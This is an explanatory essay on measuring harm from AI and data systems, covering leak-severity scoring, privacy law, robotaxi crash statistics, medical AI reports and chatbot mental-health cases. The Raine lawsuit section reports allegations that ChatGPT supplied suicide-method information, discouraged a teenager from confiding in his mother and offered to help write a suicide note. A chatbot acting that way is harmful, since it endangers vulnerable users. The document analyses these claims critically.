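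For sensitive data, this disagreement never changes the level. Multiplying 4 by the identification score gives 1, 2, 3 or 4. The lowest level includes 1, and the other levels start at 2, 3 and 4, so adding 0.5 is never enough to reach the next level. The level is therefore the same whether or not strangers got hold of the data, which is probably the first thing a victim would want to know.

It is also the biggest unknown at 302.ai. Cybernews looked at the storage from outside, while any records of earlier downloads would be with 302.ai or with Microsoft, which hosted the files. Finding no evidence of misuse is therefore weak evidence that none took place. Cybernews could say only that an accident was likely. Tech Times UK does not report how long the files were open or how many people the logs concern, and the number of people can't be inferred from the number of logs because one person can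 produce hundreds.

Investigators can get direct evidence of misuse by planting traceable information in prompts. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that researchers at the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web address and login details that existed nowhere else, so a visit to the address or an attempt to use the login would show that the prompt had reached someone who should not have had it, and which service had received it. The researchers found that outsiders had visited addresses and tried logins from the prompts.

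Dragos traced part of this to the Chinese AI company MiniMax. Its cloud systems exposed confidential data even from users who had opted out of storage, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). Planted secrets can prove that someone read and used the data, but not how many real users were harmed, and they can't detect anyone who reads the prompts without using the secrets.

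### Harm without a breach

ENISA's formula starts from a security failure, so it gives no score when a company uses data in a way that hurts someone but leaks nothing. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a person tells a chatbot that they have terminal cancer and later applies for life insurance. The insurer's AI, which has access to the chatbot's model or memory, recommends refusing cover. Nobody at the insurer has read the conversation, and the system never repeats it. If the person had not told the chatbot about the cancer, the AI might have recommended cover.

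That comparison is the counterfactual, and it is not clear-cut because life insurers usually ask about serious illness. If the applicant would have had to mention the cancer on the form anyway, the insurer would have refused cover even without the chatbot. The remaining harm is then that information shared in confidence reached someone the applicant never meant to have it.

Veitch and colleagues searched six news outlets in the US, the UK and Australia for articles from 2024 about privacy or surveillance. They kept an article if it described a real violation involving digital technology, gave some sign that people found the practice unacceptable, and mentioned a resulting harm. They left out hacks, leaks and software faults, so the 257 incidents they found, in 178 articles, all involved systems that had worked as intended.

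For each incident, the researchers mapped the route the data took from the person it was about to whoever caused the harm. In one incident, an app that gave drivers feedback on their driving collected more data than they expected. The app's maker sold the data to a broker, which sold it to the drivers' insurer, which raised the premiums of people it considered aggressive drivers. The insurer caused the loss, but it could not have done so without the app's maker and the broker. Some routes involved up to six transfers, and one violation led to five separate harms.

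Maps like this show why consent often fails to protect people. When people shared their data freely, the violation always came later, after somebody passed the data on or found another use for it. Some victims had shared nothing. In one case, the police prosecuted a person they had found through a relative's DNA on an ancestry website.

The most serious harms often required the least money and skill. Ordinary people had the means to stalk or blackmail someone, or to make fake sexual images (as Grok users did on a large scale). Mass surveillance and discrimination usually required the resources of a government or a large company. An assessor who judged severity by how sophisticated the technology was would therefore rank many cases in the wrong order.

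Veitch and colleagues also asked whether anyone could have prevented the harm while still letting people use the system for its purpose. They set aside 163 incidents, nearly all because someone's purpose was itself harmful, as when a stalker hides a tracker in a car. In 59 of the remaining 94, at least one measure would have prevented the harm completely, and in 26 more a measure might have helped or would have helped in part. Often the company only had to stop selling or sharing the data. When the researchers also required that the company keep its profit, most of the remaining remedies were partial.

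Those figures are probably optimistic, because the team counted a remedy if two of its three experts thought it plausible and generally took the most positive view. The sample covers only English-language news, and the researchers warn that their counts are not rates. They also treated targeted advertising, mass surveillance and sexual images made without consent as harmful even when the article described no injury. Few people would object to that for the images, but it is more debatable for advertising, since someone who sees an advert for shoes they looked at yesterday may not mind.

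News stories only cover harms that someone has noticed. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) instead asked people what harms they expected. It treats privacy as protection against harm from the use of personal data, rather than as secrecy or control. Participants considered AI that infers personal facts and uses them to make important decisions in either education or employment, and said whether they agreed that this would cause particular harms. The study found that these questions give reliable and consistent measurements, so they are useful for comparing how threatening people find two uses of data, perhaps before a school buys a system for either one. But people can be consistently wrong about what will happen to them, and they can't worry about a kind of inference they have never heard of.

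### Who has to be told

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The report has to include the approximate number of people, so the regulator receives the headcount that ENISA's score leaves out. (For some risky uses of data, the organisation must also assess the danger in advance, in a data protection impact assessment.)

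ENISA left it to regulators to decide which score should trigger a warning. Suppose a company reports nothing when the score is "low", tells the regulator when it is "medium", and also tells its users when it is "high" or above. Who hears about the leak of the depression logs then depends on how identifiable the company thinks the writers are. At 0.25 nobody outside the company is told, at 0.5 the regulator is, and at 0.75 the users are too. The company makes this estimate itself, and a low one saves it money and embarrassment, while users who don't know about the assessment can't correct its mistakes.

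In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that organisations should have to report a breach to the regulator only if the risk is high, and should have 96 hours to do so. A common reporting template would replace the different national forms. The change would spare companies and regulators a lot of paperwork about misdirected emails. But organisations would also no longer have to report the "medium" leak in the example, so a mistaken estimate of 0.5 would keep it from the regulator, just as a mistaken 0.25 does now.

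### What courts will pay for

The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for "non-material damage", such as distress, as well as for lost money. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to support. One man was offended by the party it linked him with and asked for €1,000, although the postal service had not passed the estimate to anyone else. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in his case that breaking the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to money. Claimants must show that they suffered damage and that the violation caused it, but the damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

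Later that year, after hackers had published data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the same court held that fear of future misuse can count as damage if the fear is well founded. In January 2024 it ruled on a case in which an electronics shop in Germany had mistakenly handed a customer's papers to another shopper and got them back within about half an hour. The court said that if the other shopper never looked at the papers, the risk of misuse was purely hypothetical, which is not enough to establish damage.

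Compensation is usually small. In November 2024, in a case about data that outsiders had collected in bulk from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data is damage in itself, even if the person feels no fear and nobody misuses the data. It suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. At that rate few people would sue alone, but 100,000 successful claims over one leak would cost the company €10 million.

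To sue in a US federal court, a person must have suffered a "concrete" injury, a rule the Supreme Court applied strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, used software that compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The software wrongly marked 8,185 people in the case as possible matches. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the court allowed those people to seek damages for the false label. The other 6,332 had the same label in their files, but no business had seen it in the period at issue, so the court found no concrete injury. It also held that a risk of future harm is not enough on its own for damages. State courts can apply looser rules.

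If a company left a user's messages about depression in open storage, the user could therefore have a claim in Germany for loss of control over them, but no case in a US federal court without some sign that a stranger had obtained them. For sensitive data, evidence of access does not change ENISA's severity level, but it can determine the outcome of a lawsuit. Such evidence, if it exists, is usually in the company's download records.

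## How is physical danger judged from crashes and injuries?

A car crash usually leaves evidence that outsiders can see, such as a dented door, a police report or a hospital bill. Some driverless cars also have public mileage records, so an assessor can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Most counts of AI failures lack such a measure of exposure. Explaining a particular crash still requires an investigation.

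### From a crash count to a crash rate

Suppose a driverless fleet covers 50 million miles in a city where human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles. The human rate is the benchmark. It stands in for the counterfactual, which here means people driving those 50 million miles instead. They would have had about 50 × 3 = 150 injury crashes. If the fleet had 30, the difference is

(150 − 30) ÷ 150 = 80% fewer

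Some of that may be luck, because the same cars could have had 25 or 38 crashes over the same distance. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, 30 observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of about 20 to 43. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is therefore 71% to 87%.

An error in the benchmark can matter more than chance, and more driving would not correct it. If human drivers on those roads really had 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, the expected number would be 75 and the reduction only 60%.

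### Finding a fair human benchmark

Crash counts for automated vehicles and human drivers come from different sources. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025 this rule covered almost any physical contact. Counts for human drivers come mostly from police reports, which typically start at $1,000 of damage.

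Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 for *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study. In one report, a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. They kept 736 crashes and judged that in 78% of them a reasonable person would not have called the police. Comparing all 736 with police records would therefore overstate the driverless cars' crash count by a factor of four or five.

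Counting only crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag removes most of the trivial ones. But NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so 102 police reports would imply 102 ÷ 0.68 = 150 actual crashes. If the 150 expected crashes in the invented case came from such a correction, leaving it out would lower the calculated reduction from 80% to 71%. The 32% is a national estimate, and reporting rates may vary by city.

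Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers also have to come from similar roads to be comparable. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, excludes freeways from both rates because it has driven relatively few miles on them. According to Waymo's safety data page, it also gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

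Crash rates for self-driving cars and human drivers should also use the same unit. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human rate should count crashed vehicles too. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the crash rate would set the human benchmark more than 40% too low.

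### What Waymo's crash record shows

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and sorts crashes into 11 types. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Waymo's cars also had fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, by more than chance would explain.

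Kusano and colleagues found no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers, but this is weak evidence of safety for rare types, which have few crashes to compare. In the IIHS study, Waymo had three crashes with cyclists that were serious enough to report, a rate 19% above the human one. The confidence interval ran from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate, so three crashes were too few to show much. Waymo's later figures, which cover far more driving, show nine injury crashes with cyclists where the benchmark predicts 65.

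Those figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%. Rear-end collisions had the smallest reduction, at 48%, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars were usually the ones hit from behind.

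Waymo's own researchers did this work, and critics object to that. Anyone can repeat the calculation, because Waymo takes its crashes from the federal reports and publishes the report numbers along with its mileage. But outsiders have no source for the mileage other than the company. 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the US site Electrek, goes too far in saying that nobody can verify such figures independently.

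### An independent check

Teoh and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different method. They started with 1,692 federal records, which covered 977 separate incidents because companies file updates and two firms may report the same crash. They excluded incidents on private property, incidents with a human at the wheel and incidents that were not really crashes, then kept only those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

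The overall result for injury crashes is almost the same as Waymo's, but the rates it is based on are very different. The table lists Waymo's rate first and the human rate second.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's figures, to June 2026 | IIHS study, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 and 3.77 (82% fewer) | 0.28 and 1.49 (81% fewer) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 and 6.71 (90% fewer) | 0.31 and 1.27 (76% fewer) |
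| Phoenix | 0.56 and 1.95 (71% fewer) | 0.25 and 1.33 (81% fewer) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 and 2.49 (65% fewer) | 0.39 and 1.73 (77% fewer) |

The human crash rate for San Francisco is five times higher in Waymo's figures than in the IIHS study. Waymo adds unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS researchers used police reports from the whole urban region, including Oakland. They were also stricter about which Waymo crashes to count. Neither method favours Waymo everywhere, since the company looks worse in its own figures than in the IIHS study for Phoenix and Los Angeles. An assessor who compared Waymo's crash rate from one source with the human rate from the other could get a misleading result.

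Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix, where human drivers crash more often, so pooling the cities could have distorted the 68% figure, as pooling jobs distorted the bias audits. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the figure only to 67%. In San Francisco alone, the reduction for all crashes was 35%.

A better objection is that nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Among the empty cars, 81% of the crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% among the occupied ones. This makes the injury rate look better, but it can't explain the whole gap, since Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the car.

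The result applies only to Waymo. No federal rule requires companies to report mileage, and Waymo's competitors publish little or none. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a raw crash count depends on both how much a system drives and how well. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report, which doesn't require mileage but can't show which company crashes more often. Even when mileage is published, it may be too small to be useful. Tesla's cars had driven about 380,000 driverless miles by late July 2026, according to 凤凰网. Human drivers, at 4.06 crashes per million miles, would have had one or two crashes over that distance, so a record of no crashes would be very weak evidence of safety.

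Teoh and colleagues note that the human crash figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a lower crash rate than the human average does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

### Why deaths take so many more miles

People die in US traffic about once every 100 million miles, far too rarely for a small fleet to show a difference. If r is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

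(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n miles without a death, set this chance to 5%. Then rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

upper bound on the death rate = 3 ÷ n

If a fleet has driven 50 million miles without a death, the rule of three shows with 95% confidence only that its death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the average for human drivers.

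In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a distance of about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Fortune (2016). Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove such cars safe before they went on sale.

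Waymo reached 271.3 million miles in June 2026 and drives millions more each week, so it has since passed RAND's figure of 275 million. But that figure assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, and with two, about 580 million. Showing that it is slightly safer would take many more miles.

Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. Human-driven vehicles in the IIHS data had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which works out to 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have none a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, the human rate gives about six fatal crashes. Even if Waymo had been in only two, chance could still account for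 the difference.

Waymo therefore uses "serious injury or worse", which combines deaths with incapacitating injuries. Its figures imply about three such crashes, against 58 expected. This is strong evidence that its cars have fewer severe crashes than expected. It would be misleading about deaths only if the cars' serious crashes were unusually likely to be fatal, and three crashes are too few to rule that out.

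### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). According to Cruise, its car could not avoid striking her. The software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

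A hit-and-run driver started the sequence. If Cruise was right that the collision was unavoidable, a human driving its car would also have hit the woman. But the software caused the dragging, and a human who had just seen her disappear under the front of the car would probably have kept the car still.

Cruise held the main evidence for the second phase, a video of the crash. Fortune (2024) reports that the company meant to play it in full at its meetings with officials, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Its staff never said aloud that the car had dragged the woman, because they preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Officials who missed the end of the video therefore learned only about the first phase. Cruise sent them the video in the following weeks.

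Cruise was intent on blaming the human driver and showed journalists an incomplete version of events, in which the crash was a hit-and-run and the robotaxi had been in the wrong place. The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues driverless permits, later accused Cruise of omitting the dragging from its original report and supplying no video, according to InsideEVs. Law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, commenting on the company's own inquiry, points out that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA (Smith, 2024). California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless operations that month.

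Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. The firm found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators, but it criticised Cruise for not pointing out the dragging when officials could not see it, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and Smith notes that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. The report's account of Cruise is probably still reliable, because so much of it embarrassed the client, but the omission does not show that GM had no part in the decisions.

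Teoh and colleagues say only that the dragging "likely further injured" the woman. How much it added to her injuries is a medical question. A crash rate would not reflect any added harm, because the event counts as one injury crash whether the car stopped at once or 20 feet later.

### Danger without a crash

A crash rate also misses dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over failures to stop for school buses (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). Cars must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. If a car drives past and no child steps out, the violation does not appear in crash statistics.

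NHTSA opened its earlier inquiry in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going round a stopped bus. Waymo told the agency that it finished correcting the software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall in December. The new investigation is a recall query, which examines whether a recall worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency says "a majority" of the incidents it identified came after the correction. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

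A majority of incidents after the correction does not show that the correction failed, because the count does not account for how much the cars drove. Waymo's fleet had driven a little over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), so it covered about 50 million in the next three months, as many as in the whole period of the IIHS study. Suppose the cars illegally passed 10 of the 1,000 stopped buses they met before the correction and 15 of the 5,000 they met afterwards. Most of the incidents would have come after the correction, even though the failure rate fell from 1% to 0.3%.

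Even so, a fully effective correction would have left almost no later incidents, so NHTSA has good reason to look into the cause. To measure how much the correction helped, the agency would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it. Waymo's sensors have probably recorded many of those encounters, but the public doesn't have the total number of incidents.

### Medical AI: warnings without rates

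Injury rates for medical AI usually cannot be calculated because the number of uses is unknown. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which does not record how many times doctors used each device. The FDA had authorised 950 medical devices with AI or machine learning functions by August 2024, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a 2025 study of MAUDE reports.

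The device with the most reports is not always the most dangerous. Suppose one AI tool for finding tumours has 40 reports and another has 10. If hospitals used the first on 2 million scans and the second on 50,000, the second has ten times as many reports per scan.

Even with a count of uses, the reports would be incomplete in a way that federal crash reports mostly aren't. A company knows when its car hits something, but if an AI tool misses a tumour, the doctor may not discover it for a year, and may then blame the disease or their own reading of the scan. According to the 2025 study, it is unclear how well a system built for medical devices in general captures the problems of AI. A wrong prediction can look like ordinary medical uncertainty, which makes it harder to recognise as a device failure than a burnt-out pump.

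*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, used the database more cautiously. It sorted the problems in reports published through August 2024 into 27 broad categories. For each device, it recorded only whether anyone had reported a given kind of problem, not how often, which is sensible for data without a denominator. However, the software category is too broad to isolate AI errors, since it covers both ordinary programs and AI systems and could include both a frozen screen and a wrong diagnosis.

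One detailed report can still justify a warning to hospitals or a test of similar devices. To calculate an error rate, the FDA would need makers or hospitals to report how many patients each tool had assessed, and somebody would have to check a sample of those assessments for unnoticed errors.

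## How can anyone tell whether a chatbot damaged a person's mental health?

Chatbot companies often have complete records of users' conversations, so an investigator can read months of messages between a chatbot and someone who later came to harm. But the records don't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, and some people start confiding in one because they are already unwell.

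In public debate, people often confuse three questions, but answering one doesn't settle the others. Courts are asking whether a chatbot contributed to one person's harm. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has estimated how many of its users are in distress, whatever the cause. Researchers run trials to learn whether chatbots make people feel better or worse on average.

### The death of Adam Raine

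Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took care.

The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son, Adam, information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note. According to the complaint's counts from the chat logs, reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

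OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows that the teenager's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also says he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get round the warnings, and that the family quoted only selected chats, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either side's reading.

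Neither side's totals are strong evidence. A reply that urges someone to ring a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions may be attempts to help. The 100 referrals are just as hard to interpret, because that count and the count of 377 flagged messages come from opposing sides and may not cover the same messages. If they do, and each referral answered a different flagged message, roughly a quarter of the flagged messages got one. ChatGPT's replies in the last few conversations probably matter more than any total.

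The timing is ambiguous too. The parents' later filing, *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April, and that the share with self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. The chatbot may have deepened his crisis, he may have turned to it more because he was already in crisis, or both may have happened, each making the other worse.

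### What a court has to decide

Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The conduct doesn't have to be the only cause, but it generally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. The family has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

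OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant but not decisive. American courts generally hold a defendant responsible for harming someone even if the person was already vulnerable. The evidence helps OpenAI to the extent that it suggests Adam would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT. His parents can reply that he had lived with those thoughts for years.

*OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that OpenAI also blames any harm on his "misuse" of ChatGPT and notes that its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. This looks like the weaker part of its defence, because under California's instructions misuse defeats a product liability claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI ran software to detect messages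 about self-harm, so it evidently expected some users to send them.

A jury can also divide fault between several parties in percentages. Those percentages are the jury's judgement of blame, so they don't measure how much the software contributed to a death.

Chatbot use before a suicide is weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed to the death. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year, about nine in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

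Courts that hear cases about toxic chemicals sometimes use population studies to estimate the chance that an exposure caused a particular person's illness:

probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

Relative risk is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among similar people who were not. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people at a certain level of distress die in a year if they don't use a chatbot, and 15 in every 100,000 die if they do. The relative risk is 1.5. Five of the 15 deaths are extra, so the probability that the chatbot caused any one of the 15 is a third. A family suing over one of those deaths would lose on that evidence alone, because it must show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death, which would take a relative risk above 2.

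Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of that ratio for suicide and chatbots. Courts have to rely on the details of each case, and evidence from chat logs can put the probability well above or below the average. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, negligence and wrongful death claims are likewise likely to depend on causation and the facts of each case.

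### Where the lawsuits stand

On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 other suits against OpenAI so that one court could manage them. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that the Raines opposed the grouping. The order also paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over. By 1 December 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

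A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. The families say that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects in a product. If OpenAI wins this point, the families could still sue for negligence but would have to prove the company was careless.

The newest cases differ from Raine in ways that matter for causation. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and died in April 2026. His father told reporters that the family had never worried about the technology. According to the lawsuit, Mathias first expressed suicidal thoughts to the chatbot in late March 2026, after it had taken on the role of a philosophy mentor. If he had no earlier history of suicidal thoughts, OpenAI can't use the argument it makes about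 Adam Raine. But parents often don't know what a teenager is thinking, so a family's belief that he was well is not strong evidence.

At least three of the coordinated suits come from users who are still alive, which gives investigators more evidence. Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a symptom ask whether the symptom began after the first dose, eased when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they started again. Investigators can ask the same questions about a user's delusions and their chatbot use. The answers are less reliable than for a drug, since a person may stop using the chatbot because they are already recovering.

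State governments have found a way to sue without proving what caused any one death. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed suits in October 2026, mainly charging that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A court can decide whether a safety claim was misleading by comparing it with what the company knew. The states cite suicides and delusions as examples of harm, but their main charge doesn't depend on any one of them.

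### What 0.15% of users means

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate comes to at least 1.2 million people a week.

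OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Adding these figures would count some people more than once, because one user can show both.

To find these conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what a sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and the company then used them to measure how often such conversations occur in real use. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system flags some conversations wrongly and misses others, but it has not published the error rates.

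Errors matter a great deal when the thing to be detected is rare. Suppose that 0.15% is simply the share of users the system flags, and that it catches 80% of those who really are planning suicide. The true share is then

(flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

where the false alarm rate is the share of all other users whom the system flags by mistake, such as a novelist or a worried friend.

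| False alarm rate | True share of users | People per week | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19% | 1.5 million | 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.13% | 1 million | 67% |
| 0.10% | 0.06% | 500,000 | 33% |

A system that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users would still be wrong about two thirds of the people it flagged. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected its estimate for such errors, and it warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve.

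The detection rate is uncertain as well. OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that its software sometimes underestimates how serious a message is, and notes in a later post that signs of risk can be spread over many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. The 0.15% figure covers explicit signs, so it leaves out anyone who only hints.

If 1.2 million people were at risk each week, the total for the year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by counting how many of the people it flags in one week are flagged again later.

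### Comparing users with everyone else

The estimate counts people who showed distress while using ChatGPT. It can't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed, or whether ChatGPT users are worse off than other people. Comparing users with the general population would require a matching figure, and the obvious candidates don't match.

The US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health estimated that 3.7 million adults, about 1.4%, made a suicide plan in 2023. That is nine times OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers a year instead of a week. The weekly equivalent depends on how long each person was at risk:

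weekly share = 1.4% × (weeks at risk ÷ 52)

If each person was at risk for one week, the weekly share would be 0.03%, and ChatGPT's users would look five times worse than average. If each person was at risk for ten weeks, the weekly share would be 0.27%, and ChatGPT's users would look better than average. The weekly share would match the figure for ChatGPT's users at about five and a half weeks.

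Survey respondents also answer direct questions, whereas OpenAI sees only what users choose to type. ChatGPT's users include teenagers and people in countries where suicide rates are very different from the US rate. A fair comparison would require asking users and non-users of the same age and country the same questions in the same week. Even then, a higher rate among users wouldn't prove harm, since people in distress may seek out a chatbot because it is free and available at three in the morning.

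To tell whether ChatGPT harmed people in distress, an assessor would have to know how it responded to them and what happened to them next. OpenAI reports that its October 2025 update cut responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it doesn't give the starting rate. A fall from 10% to 3.5% would leave ten times as many bad responses as a fall from 1% to 0.35%.

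OpenAI reported that its updated model met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. The remaining 9% shouldn't be applied to 1.2 million people, because the company chose conversations in which the model was likely to fail. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion. Clinicians who rated whether a response was desirable agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

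### What trials have found

Randomized trials can separate a chatbot's effects from differences between the people who choose to use it, because researchers assign participants to conditions at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, 2025) reports one of the largest such trials. The researchers assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

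People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier afterward than those who could choose their topic, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions seemed better than text at first, but this advantage faded among heavy users. People who used ChatGPT more each day, in whatever form, were lonelier, more dependent on it and spent less time with other people.

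Randomisation doesn't support the result about heavy use, which news reports tend to pick out. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how long to use it beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people lonelier.

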